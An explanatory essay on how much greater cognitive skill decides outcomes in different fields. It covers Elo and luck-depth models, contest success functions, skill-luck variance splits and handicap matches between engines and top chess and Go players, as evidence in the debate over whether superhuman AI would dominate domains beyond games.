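# Where greater cognitive skill wins decisively and where it does not

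## What steep and flat returns to skill mean

In some contests, such as chess, the better thinker wins almost every time. Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player in history, would lose badly to Stockfish, a free chess program, according to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*. Being well rested would not change the result. Thinking better is a less reliable advantage in predicting elections or share prices. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* recounts the findings of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the scoring of political predictions. He found that supposed experts predicted poorly and that confident pundits did worst of all. Nobody picks winning shares nearly as reliably as a chess engine wins games.

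Software already beats everyone at chess. Whether artificial intelligence that exceeded the best humans at thinking in general would also beat everyone at politics, business and war depends partly on how much extra skill helps in each field. People use several different ideas to describe how much it helps.

### The basic terms

The *return to skill* in an activity is how much greater skill increases the chance or size of success. The return is steep if the increase is large and flat if there is hardly any. A spelling contest has a steep return, since a child who knows far more words than the others will nearly always outlast them. A raffle has no return, because thinking about which ticket to buy doesn't change the odds.

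*Luck* is the part of an outcome that the competitors' skill does not determine. Two equally good salespeople may end the year with very different sales because a large factory opened in one's district. Luck in this sense need not be random. Somebody had reasons for building the factory, but it counts as luck because it had nothing to do with how well either of them sells.

*Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Mental arithmetic had a lot of it, as pocket calculators show, while forks, an example from Grace (2022), *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, are already about 95 percent as good as they can be. Headroom is hard to measure because in most fields nobody has seen the best possible performance. In chess, we can estimate a lower bound from the size of the head start a human needs against a computer. *Does Forecasting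 Have Room At The Top?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that a one-pawn handicap was enough to restore the human's superiority when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, and that by 2026 computers could give away about 2.4 pawns. Top human play therefore falls short of perfect play by at least that much. This method doesn't work for rivalry between governments, where there is no equivalent handicap.

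*Irreducible error* is the error that remains in a prediction however able the predictor is. Anyone who must call the toss of a fair coin will be wrong half the time, and so will a genius. A little algebra makes the idea exact. Let *p* be the chance of rain tomorrow given everything that anyone could find out today, and let *f* be the chance that a forecaster announces. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and score the forecast by the square of its distance from what happens, so that lower is better. (Forecasters call this the Brier score.) The expected score is

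*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Greater skill reduces the term (*f* − *p*)², which falls to zero when the forecaster announces exactly the right chance, but it cannot change *p*(1 − *p*). If the true chance is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 60 percent can expect a score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21, which is less than 5 percent better.

Nobody observes *p*. Every living forecaster may give an event a 70 percent chance when someone with a better model of the atmosphere would give it 95 percent. In that case, much of the error that seemed irreducible was due to ignorance. Most of the disagreement described below is about how much of the error is irreducible.

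A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. A shareholder with 51 percent of a company's votes has one, but a shareholder with 30 percent may be the largest owner by far and still lose when the others vote together. The best trader in a market is more like the 30 percent shareholder, making more money than anyone else without controlling the market.

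### Better work, bigger rewards and higher ceilings

People who say skill matters a great deal in a field may mean that the work gets much better as skill rises. This is a steep return in *performance*. A stronger chess player finds better moves, and a stronger mathematician proves theorems that a weaker one cannot.

The same remark may instead concern the *reward* for a given improvement in the work. A sprinter who runs the hundred meters one percent faster gains about a tenth of a second, which can be the difference between fourth place and a gold medal. Similarly, *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* (2026) observes that somebody whose forecasts are consistently a few percent better than those of the vast majority can make billions on stock markets. In the rain example, a mediocre forecaster was only a few percent worse than a perfect one. So a huge fortune may come from only very slightly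 better foresight (or from luck).

Or the remark may mean that the *ceiling* is high, with a lot of room left for improvement. A lopsided record doesn't show this, because when the result depends only on who is better, a small advantage can be enough to win every time. In an invented example from Astral Codex Ten, top humans play chess at 99 percent of perfection and machines at 99.9 percent, and the machines might still win every game.

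A field can also have a high ceiling but a flat return to skill. Medicine has far to go, since many diseases have no cure. But even a cleverer researcher who has designed the right trial must wait for the patients' results, and extra skill adds little during the wait.

An AI system could overwhelm its human competitors in a field with a low ceiling on skill if small advantages bring large rewards there. It could also reason far better than humans and gain little from it if success in the field depends on something else, such as existing wealth, a trusted name or the legal right to hold office.

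### Two ways for a return to be flat

In some activities the best humans have already reached the limit. Two adults who know tic-tac-toe will draw every game, and a superintelligent machine playing by the rules would draw against either of them. But a little knowledge of the game helps a lot against a six-year-old who has not yet learned to block. The return to skill is therefore steep up to a certain level and flat beyond it. "Flat" describes the return over part of the range of ability, so the same field can be steep elsewhere in that range.

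In other activities there may be plenty of room to do better, but noise and other people's actions outweigh whatever skill contributes. A campaign manager can run an excellent campaign and lose because the economy weakened in September, or because the other candidate hired somebody just as good. Noise tends to cancel out when a skilled person can repeat the same small bet often enough. A card counter with a one percent edge loses on many evenings but comes out ahead over the year. Repetition doesn't cancel out the effect of opponents, because they watch what works, copy it and defend against it.

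Sometimes the people who run a contest flatten the return to skill on purpose. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because spectators would not pay to watch a foregone conclusion. Astral Codex Ten therefore describes sport as a domain optimized against prediction. The players have trained since childhood, but their skill decides less than one would expect because every team has about the same amount of it. If one of these teams played a local school, its greater skill would decide the game.

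Results do not always show which of these situations produced them. Suppose the leading experts in a field perform about equally well, and extra talent seems to make no difference among them. They may have reached the limit of what is possible. Noise may be hiding real differences between them. Or they may be about equally far below the limit, because human brains are similar and the experts all had the same training. A machine would gain nothing in the first case, perhaps something in the second, and possibly a great deal in the third.

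### The claim about AI

Sports analysts like to place games on a line from pure luck to pure skill, with roulette at one end and chess at the other. The claim examined here extends that line to the rest of human activity and holds that a domain's place on it predicts where superhuman AI would dominate. AI would win outright near the chess end and have a modest edge or none near the roulette end. This claim opposes the view that AI will soon far surpass the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, which Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, attributes to many people who work on AI safety. That view requires what Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call "ample headroom" above humans in nearly all domains, which they say people often assume without argument.

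Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* makes the claim briefly. In chess, both players see the whole board and the rules involve no chance, so better algorithms and more computing power always make a program stronger. Most important tasks, such as inventing a technology or running an organization, depend at least as much on knowledge. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a longer argument and add predictions in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

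Narayanan and Kapoor's essay treats AI as a transformative technology comparable to electricity, whose effects will take decades to arrive and which people can keep under control. Their argument about games is part of their description of a world with far more advanced AI than that of 2025. They focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Humans, they say, have gained power through knowledge and tools while their biology has hardly changed. They therefore compare an AI system with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which the AI is the more intelligent of the two.

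Chess seems to be a counterexample, since a human who teams up with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that human abilities have important limits, notably speed, and that chess punishes slowness, but that most areas do not require rapid sequential calculation or fast reactions. In the few that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people stay in charge of the whole. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan's thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess." He divides the limits on human ability into computational ones, as in chess, intrinsic ones, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research.

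Narayanan and Kapoor predict from this that human limitations are serious enough for AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many other areas, including some that feature in the main hopes and fears about AI, they expect a high irreducible error and think that humans already perform close to that limit. Their argument needs both claims, because even where irreducible error is high, a machine could still outperform human forecasters whose error was well above the minimum.

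They then make predictions in two areas that others can check. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. An AI that beats one unaided amateur would therefore not count against the prediction. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

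Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about persuasion depends largely on its wording about self-interest. They discuss an earlier evaluation of language models in which some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking with the AI, while others stood to give up a £20 bonus to charity. Because people often donate to charity voluntarily, success in such tests does not, in their view, necessarily show that an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. Even if they are right, "irreducible error" may not be the right name for what protects people here. They define it in terms of the inherent randomness of the phenomenon, which suits an election forecast. But a person who refuses to hand over her savings is not behaving randomly. She has interests of her own, and these are a different source of flat returns to skill.

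The authors admit that it is unclear how much slack to allow for minor, well-known human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting (saying 90 percent about things that happen 70 percent of the time) or limited patience in persuasion. This uncertainty could matter a lot. If a machine beat every human team only because it was better calibrated, readers would disagree about whether the prediction was false or the margin fell within the allowed slack. Another difficulty is that forecasting contests can only rank forecasters against one another, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also criticizes one such comparison for including questions about football goals and temperature records.

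Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their argument, saying that it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need a deeper analysis. Evidence from battles is therefore relevant to the general claim about skill and luck, but it cannot confirm or refute their version of that claim.

The essay argues that if AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than humans who use AI, controlling them becomes much easier, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. But a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes the core of the thesis as a causal account of how AI affects society, not any specific impact. In a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through AI systems that improve themselves. So if the prediction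 about forecasting failed, much of the framework would still hold, but the claim that humans are already near the limit would be weakened.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible and that forecasting is a good example, but sees "no reason to place this at the human level." *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the limit people had reached in protein-structure prediction and theorem proving was only a human one, and that both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already proving false.

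## Models of how a skill gap becomes a chance of winning

Chess rating systems and economic models of lobbying use almost the same equation to convert a difference in ability into a chance of winning. The equation specifies how steeply that chance rises with skill. With one small addition, it also distinguishes contests in which the chance rises slowly from those in which no amount of skill can guarantee a win.

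### The logistic curve and Elo ratings

Suppose that a single number describes each player's skill, and that the chance of one player beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers, *s*. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, set out what a sensible curve must do. The chance of winning must rise with *s*, it must approach certainty for an infinitely good player, and the two players' chances must add up to one. Many curves meet these conditions. The most popular is the logistic curve:

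*f*(*s*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

Here *e* is about 2.718. Equal players each win half the time. A player one unit better wins 73 percent of the time, and a player three units better wins 95 percent. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model after the two people who described it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had published it in 1929.

Chess players use the same curve in different units. The physicist Arpad Elo devised their rating system, and FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) gives the formula that the international chess federation uses. A player rated *d* points above the opponent has an expected score of

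*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. A draw counts as half a win, so a player who averages 0.64 over a hundred games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72. One unit of *s* equals about 174 Elo points.

The first 400 points of advantage raise the expected score by 0.41 and the next 400 by only 0.08. Extra skill therefore raises the expected score most against an equal opponent and very little against one the player already beats nearly every time.

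Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* derives Elo's formula from a simple model of a game. Each player's performance varies from day to day around his or her rating, and whoever performs better that day wins. If the variation follows the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the model gives exactly Elo's formula. Under this model, a player rated 2,500 performs between 2,229 and 3,049 about 95 percent of the time, so a weaker player having a good day can beat a stronger one having a bad day.

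Real games have fitted the formula only roughly. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, examined five years of FIDE-rated games and found that players with a 200-point lead scored 68 percent, where the formula predicted 76. Players rated near 1,000 should have scored 8 percent against opponents rated near 1,400 but scored 19. Sonas attributed the mismatch to inaccurate ratings rather than to the formula. Newcomers had entered the list with ratings that were too low and had taken rating points from their opponents, until players rated 1,000 points apart were playing as if they were barely 600 apart. Measuring skill badly makes its effect on results look smaller than it is. FIDE raised the lower ratings in March 2024 to correct the problem.

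### Luck and depth

An infinitely good player always wins under the Bradley-Terry model, which can't be right for backgammon. Jerdee and Newman therefore add a luck parameter, α, and a depth parameter, β:

*f*(*s*) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + *e*^(−β*s*))

We can think of α as the share of games that a coin toss decides, while skill decides the rest in the usual way. An infinitely good player wins all the games of skill and half the coin tosses, for a total of (1 − α) + α/2 = 1 − α/2. If α is 0.2, nobody can win more than 90 percent of the time. This meaning of luck is narrower than the everyday one because it excludes upsets that happen only when players are fairly close in skill.

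The depth parameter, β, stretches or squeezes the curve sideways. Jerdee and Newman define two players as one level apart if the better one wins 73 percent of the games that skill decides. β is the number of levels between a typical pair of competitors. The backgammon champion William Robertie proposed nearly the same measure in 1980. Chess, which people play at every standard from beginner to grandmaster, is deep in this sense.

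Luck and shallowness can both keep a favorite from winning, but a large enough skill gap overcomes only shallowness. For example, compare a shallow game with no luck (α = 0, β = 0.5) and a deep game with some luck (α = 0.2, β = 5). At a gap of one unit, the better player wins 62 percent of the time in the shallow game and 89 percent in the deep one. At a gap of ten units, the figures are 99 percent and 90 percent, and luck keeps the second from rising any further.

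Jerdee and Newman fitted the two parameters to fifteen sets of results. The table covers nine of them, and the last column gives the formula's result for two competitors a typical distance apart in skill, using Jerdee and Newman's estimates.

| Contest | Depth (β) | Luck (α) | How often the stronger of a typical pair wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 | 65% |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 | 70% |
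| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 74% |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 | 80% |
| Men's international soccer | 1.73 | 0.04 | 84% |
| Hiring between computer science departments | 4.25 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Captive baboons | 13.19 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Captive mice | 26.48 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Captive hyenas | 100.58 | 0.02 | 99% |

A department "wins" when another department hires somebody it trained. The mice have a clear dominance hierarchy, but the weaker mouse still wins about one encounter in eight, however far apart the two are in rank. For the sports and games, the estimates of luck are so uncertain that the true value could be zero.

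Chess comes out shallower than soccer, but Jerdee and Newman warn that depth depends on who is competing as well as on the game, so a tournament for grandmasters has few levels even though chess has many. Newman makes the same point about basketball in the University of Michigan's *'Shallow' sports and 'deep' social hierarchies* (2024). He says it "is not actually a shallow sport," but people avoid lopsided matches to keep games exciting, whereas hyenas don't choose their encounters that way.

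The model also has limits that matter for fields such as politics. It covers only contests between two sides, so it cannot describe an election in which the whole field competes at once, according to the same article. It also gives each competitor a single number, so it cannot represent patterns like rock-paper-scissors, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Jerdee and Newman found that a model allowing such patterns did better than theirs on the dogs, baboons, sparrows and hyenas, but worse on most of the other data.

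### The economists' version

Economists call an equation of this kind a contest success function. They apply it to lobbying, lawsuits and wars, where the contestants spend money or effort and only one of them gets the prize. The best-known version bears the name of the economist Gordon Tullock. If one side commits *x* and the other *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*).

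*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) points out that only the ratio of the two budgets matters, so doubling both changes nobody's chances. The exponent *r* determines how much an advantage raises the chance of winning. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which basic assumptions lead to a formula based on the ratio of efforts and which to one based on the difference.

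For two contestants, a little algebra turns the ratio formula into the chess formula. Dividing top and bottom by *x*^*r* gives 1 / (1 + (*y*/*x*)^*r*), which equals

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(ln *x* − ln *y*))).

This is the logistic curve, with the logarithm of skill in place of the rating and *r* in place of β. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) notes that adding a certain kind of random noise to each side's effort produces Tullock's contest, much as Berg did for chess. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) mixes the economists' formula with a fair coin toss, as Jerdee and Newman do with α, and its main results about contests made up of many battles still hold.

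A side that is twice as skilled as its opponent wins 53 percent of the time if *r* is 0.2, which spectators could easily mistake for an even match. It wins 67 percent of the time if *r* is 1 and 97 percent if *r* is 5. To win nine times in ten, a contestant must be about 1.6 times as skilled as the opponent at *r* = 5, 9 times as skilled at *r* = 1, and about 59,000 times as skilled at *r* = 0.2. So a flat enough curve can limit a very able contestant almost as much as a ceiling can, although in principle enough skill would still overcome the flat curve.

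Skill at diplomacy, unlike money, has no clear unit, so nobody knows what "twice as good" means. If we redefined skill as its own square, every ratio of 2 would become a ratio of 4 and every exponent would halve, with no change in who wins. A claim that *r* is low in some field therefore means little unless it comes with a way to measure the skill. Jerdee and Newman deal with this by fixing how widely skill is spread among the competitors, which is another reason their depths describe a group of players.

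### Splitting a season into skill and luck

Sports statisticians often have only a league table. They can still estimate how much of it reflects luck, using a method that the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin popularized in his book *The Success Equation*. Think of each team's share of wins as its true ability plus luck. If the two are independent, their variances add (variance is the average squared distance from the mean):

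observed variance = skill variance + luck variance.

The estimate of luck variance assumes that a coin toss decides every game. One toss, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Averaging over *n* games divides this by *n*, so the luck variance of a season is about 0.25/*n*. It is slightly lower when teams are unequal, because lopsided games are less uncertain. Over a 162-game baseball season, luck alone would give teams' winning percentages a standard deviation of about four percentage points, or six wins.

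Mauboussin used this split to place sports on a continuum from luck to skill. Connerly, in *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory*, repeated the exercise with his own data. He put luck's share of the variation at 5.6 percent in tennis, 13.4 percent in basketball, 26.8 percent in English Premier League soccer and 34.4 percent in baseball. He explains the differences partly by the many chances to score in tennis and basketball, and by the greater control a single player has when fewer others are on the court.

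Season length also explains much of this ranking. A basketball team plays 82 games and a Premier League club plays 38. If basketball also had a 38-game season, the formula would put its luck share at about 25 percent, nearly the same as soccer's. Tennis has the lowest luck share partly because Connerly used players' lifetime records, which contain far more matches than one season. The soccer figure is less reliable than the others because many soccer games end in draws, which a coin toss cannot produce.

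Jerdee and Newman's table reverses part of the order, with soccer deeper than basketball. Their soccer data came from national teams, and the gap between a small island and Brazil is far wider than the gap between two Premier League clubs. Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Ludometrics*, define luck as the complement of the variation in skill within a given population of players. Under this definition, the amount of luck in soccer is undefined until someone specifies who is playing.

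The split still helps predict future results. If luck accounts for a third of the variation in baseball records, a team that won 60 percent of its games this year should expect to win about 57 percent next year with the same players. Mauboussin looks for this kind of persistence to judge whether a result reflects skill. In a league of coin tossers, this year's champion would be no more likely than any other player to win next year.

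### Why better players can make luck matter more

Ted Williams batted over .400 in 1941, and no major league baseball player has done so since. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Mauboussin credits the biologist Stephen Jay Gould with the explanation that teams began to recruit worldwide and coach better, which raised the general standard and narrowed the differences between players. A batter as good as Williams would no longer stand so far above the rest. Mauboussin calls this the *paradox of skill*: as competitors become more equal in skill, luck decides more of the differences in their results.

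Suppose that true ability in a league has a standard deviation of 10 points and luck has a standard deviation of 5. Luck then accounts for 25 of the 125 units of total variance, or 20 percent. Now suppose every team improves, with the weak ones improving most, until the standard deviation of ability falls to 5 points. Luck now accounts for 50 percent of the variance, although its standard deviation is still 5 points and every team plays better.

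Skill still matters as much as it did. A team that gained ten points of ability would do ten points better in either league, but no team is now ten points better than its rivals.

Researchers who study only successful people run into the same problem, which they call *range restriction*. The link between skill and outcome looks weaker when everyone in the sample is about equally skilled. In the first league above, the correlation between ability and results is 0.89. Among teams whose abilities had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the correlation would be 0.45, with the same rules and the same amount of luck. A weak correlation among chief executives or fund managers is therefore poor evidence about what someone with skill far outside their range could do.

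### Repeated play

A small edge adds up over many plays, as it does for the card counter. A player who wins 53 percent of independent plays will win a majority of 100 of them about 69 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,000 about 97 percent of the time. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of plays, but the typical random swing grows only with the square root of that number. A player with half the edge therefore needs about four times as many plays to be equally sure of coming out ahead. Investors use the term *breadth* for the number of independent decisions over which someone can repeat an edge.

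Repetition also raises the limit that luck places on a skilled player's chance of winning. A player who wins at most 90 percent of single games can win 99.9 percent of best-of-nine matches.

This makes it hard to say whether a game is one of skill or of luck. *Beyond Chance?*, a study of online poker, found that players who did well in one half-year tended to do well in the next, which rules out pure chance. It argues that whether skill outweighs chance depends on how many hands count as "the game of poker." *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* makes a similar point with two invented games that require exactly the same knowledge as ordinary chess. In "deca-chess", the players play a whole match instead of one game, which gives the better player a greater advantage. "Coin-chess" adds luck, which reduces the better player's advantage.

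The calculation depends heavily on the plays being independent. If the 1,000 plays share an influence, such as the state of the economy, that gives any two results a correlation of just 0.01, they are equivalent to only about 91 independent plays. The chance of winning a majority then falls from 97 percent to roughly 70. Adding more plays hardly helps, because the shared influence doesn't average out. The calculation also assumes that the contest can be repeated, but a general who loses the first battle may have no army left for the second, and a president who misjudges a crisis can't replay it.

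### Beyond the human range

Most of the data behind these curves come from competitors of fairly similar ability, which greatly limits what anyone can learn from them. Jerdee and Newman explain that high luck and low depth look almost the same when there are few mismatches. For example, when players are half a unit apart, the better one wins 62 percent of the time both in a game with no luck and a depth of 1 and in a game with α = 0.5 and a depth of 2. An infinitely good player would win every time in the first game but only 75 percent of the time in the second. Politics and business have the same problem, since the people who compete at the top differ only somewhat in ability.

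Chess is one of the few activities with players far above the human range, so Elo's formula can be tested at that level. Berg compared about 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2,000 with nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated from 2,901 to 3,496. The weaker player did somewhat better than the formula predicts among people, as Sonas also found, and somewhat worse among programs. The errors were small, so the formula remained a fair approximation. This only partly tests whether the curve holds across the gap between people and machines, because the programs were playing each other. Their ratings also come from a separate list, on which a 100-point gap may not represent the same difference in skill as it does among people.

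Berg's data also show draws becoming more common as skill rises. Equally rated people drew between 35 and 55 percent of their games, depending on how strong they were, and equally rated programs drew between 46 and 84 percent. If a game ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, which nobody has proved, then no player could beat a perfect one. The logistic curve has no such limit. It may work well for a superhuman player against people, who are far from perfect, but fail for the same player against another machine.

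The rules of chess fix the board and the pieces, but a weaker company or guerrilla army can often change the contest. In the same interview, Mauboussin advises favorites to simplify the game and underdogs to complicate it. His example is David, who took off his armor and used a sling instead of fighting Goliath hand to hand. A weaker side has more reason to try such tactics the further behind it is, so a curve fitted to evenly matched rivals may overstate how often a vastly more capable opponent would win.

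## Ratings and handicap matches in chess, Go and games of chance

Games offer the cleanest measurements of how much skill helps, because huge numbers of people play them under identical rules and with recorded results. Many countries restrict games that depend mainly on chance, and courts have disagreed about whether poker is one of them. To help answer such questions, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) collected millions of results in *Measuring skill and chance in games*.

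### What millions of results show

Duersch and colleagues gave every player a starting rating of zero and updated it after each match:

new rating = old rating + *k* × (result − expected score).

The expected score comes from Elo's formula, and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A player who beats a stronger opponent therefore gains more points than one who beats a beginner. The number *k* sets how far one result moves a rating. If *k* is too low, ratings are slow to reflect a player's improvement, and if it is too high, each lucky win changes them too much. For each game, the researchers chose the *k* whose ratings best predicted the results.

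In a game of pure chance, past results don't help predict future ones, so the best *k* is close to zero and everyone keeps nearly the same rating. The spread of ratings therefore indicates how much skill matters. The table covers players with at least 25 matches. Its last column gives the number of matches a player one standard deviation better than the opponent must play to have a 75 percent chance of winning most of them.

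| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score when one standard deviation better | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Chess with half the results randomized | 45 | 56% | 27 |
| Skat (a German card game) | 29 | 54% | 65 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 53% | 105 |

To create a benchmark for a game that is half luck, Duersch and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen half of chess results with random wins, losses and draws. The spread of ratings fell by about three-quarters. Poker's spread is even narrower. They had to replace three in every four chess results to match it, which suggests that poker depends mostly on chance by this test.

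Nobody could score more than 75 percent at the half-random chess. Poker may not have a similar ceiling, since its narrow spread of ratings may come partly from shallow competition.

Like depth, the spread depends heavily on which players the researchers count. When they included every poker player, even those with a single match, the standard deviation fell from 23 to 6, and the number of matches needed rose from 105 to 1,471. Many of those players had played too few matches for their ratings to move far from zero. The order of Go and chess in the table is not very informative either, because the Go games come from an open website and the chess games from a database of slow, serious play.

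### Making a living from a small edge

Duersch and colleagues give two reasons why some people can play poker for a living even if it is mostly chance. Professionals play an enormous number of matches, often several at once, and they look for weak opponents. The typical gap between two opponents was 0.66 standard deviations in chess and 1.32 in two-player poker.

A player who wins 53.3 percent of poker tournaments has an edge of 3.3 percentage points, which is easy to miss because the standard error of the winning percentage (the typical error due to luck) is still about 5 points after 105 tournaments. Duersch and colleagues cite studies that counted single hands of poker and found that skill began to outweigh chance after roughly 750 to 1,500 hands. The 1,500 figure is for one of the best players against one of the worst.

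Marco Lambrecht, one of the three researchers, also found that the spread of poker ratings narrows in faster games and at higher stakes. Faster games leave less time to think. Higher stakes may drive away weak players, which would be another case of range restriction.

The same noise affects results for computers. Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, but each needed thousands of hands to show that it was winning through skill. Playing poker perfectly is also different from winning as much as possible. Lantz, in *Go lives*, explains that a perfect strategy gives opponents nothing to exploit but "leaves lots of money on the table." A skilled human who has spotted a weak opponent's habits could win more from that opponent than a program playing the perfect strategy would.

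### The gap between engines and champions

Human chess ratings run from about 1,000 for a novice to over 2,800 for the world champion, according to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020). The strongest program in Berg's data was rated 3,496. If the champion's and the program's ratings were directly comparable, the gap would be about 700 points, and Elo's formula would give the program an expected score of 98 percent. The champion might then get four draws and no wins in a hundred games. Anicker (2025) similarly judges, in *When machines take over*, that no elite player could hope to win a single game against the best engine.

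The rating lists show that engines are far ahead of people, but subtracting one rating from the other is a poor guide to how far, because people and engines almost never play each other in rated games. If someone added 300 points to every engine's rating, the predictions for games between engines would stay the same, but the gap between engines and people would grow from 700 to 1,000 points. The expected score against the champion would rise only from 98.3 to 99.7 percent, so even a long match would give little evidence of which gap was right.

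### Playing without a rook

A handicap gives a better measurement because it makes the result uncertain again. In chess, the stronger side can start with a piece missing, which players call giving odds. Leela Chess Zero is a free program that learned chess largely by playing against itself, and volunteers have built versions of it for odds games. The table shows how some of these versions did against strong humans. It lists times as the starting allowance plus the seconds added after each move.

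| Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Opponents | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 18 | 83% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 59 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | Players rated 1,900 to 2,463 | 31 | 71% |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | Mostly young juniors | 5 | 50% |
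| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 34 | 41% |

The Lenderman result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The next three rows come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), an account by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers. He describes a match with prize money for the human players, who gathered at a chess club and mostly played on real boards, which made cheating much harder than online.

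Kaufman converted the results into ratings on the human scale. The players who received a rook in Jerusalem had an average rating of 2,166. Leela scored 71 percent against them, the score expected of a player rated 155 points higher, so it performed at 2,321 despite the missing rook. In the three-minute games, it performed at 2,909. Leela played at about the same speed in both, so most of the difference of nearly 600 points probably comes from the extra time the humans had in Jerusalem. Some of it may also be because the Jerusalem players were young and probably better than their ratings, and because Leela tends to allow weaker players early draws.

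Time matters so much because a player who starts a rook down should lose against perfect play. Leela wins only if the human makes mistakes, so it keeps the position complicated until that happens. Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess engines, notes that in odds games finding the best move matters much less than keeping the tension, and that Leela must often accept an even worse position to create chances. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook up beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by another engine, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent.

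Kaufman also estimated the rating a human needs to break even with Leela in slow games. He put it at about 2,600 if Leela gives a knight, 2,400 if it gives a rook and perhaps 2,000 if it gives two knights. He values a missing knight at about three pawns and a missing rook at about four, so an extra pawn's worth of material makes up for about 200 rating points in that range. These are rough guesses by someone involved in the project, and there are few slow games at knight odds to support them. But if they are right, the world's best players should still beat Leela in a slow game when it gives them a knight. In three-minute games, Leela can give players of similar strength a rook and win comfortably.

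According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. With three minutes each and no added time, Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games against strong masters. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 points to 14. He had lost more than he won on his first day, and he credited his practice in games where Leela had no queen at all. Because Xiong won only after many people had tried, his score probably overstates how well a player of his strength would usually do.

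### Two stones in Go

Go players have long used handicaps. The weaker player takes Black and places extra stones on the board before White's first move. Two stones are worth about 18 points, while in an even game White usually gets about 7 points for moving second.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, took two stones against KataGo, a free program that is among the strongest in the world. He chose the handicap himself. Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would give him the advantage. Shin had five hours for each game, and KataGo had 20 seconds for each move.

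Shin lost the first game after KataGo's unusual second move upset a month of preparation. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game KataGo chose a long, intricate opening sequence in which one slip can ruin a position, and that Shin played more than 50 moves of it without error. By then a quarter of the board was settled, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

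Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed, says Shin had memorized the answers from KataGo itself. KataGo had no information that its opponent was a human who could have memorized them. In the third game, Shin deliberately gave up some points to simplify the position, as Mauboussin advises favorites to do. Although Shin was the weaker player, he started ahead, and a simple game protected his lead.

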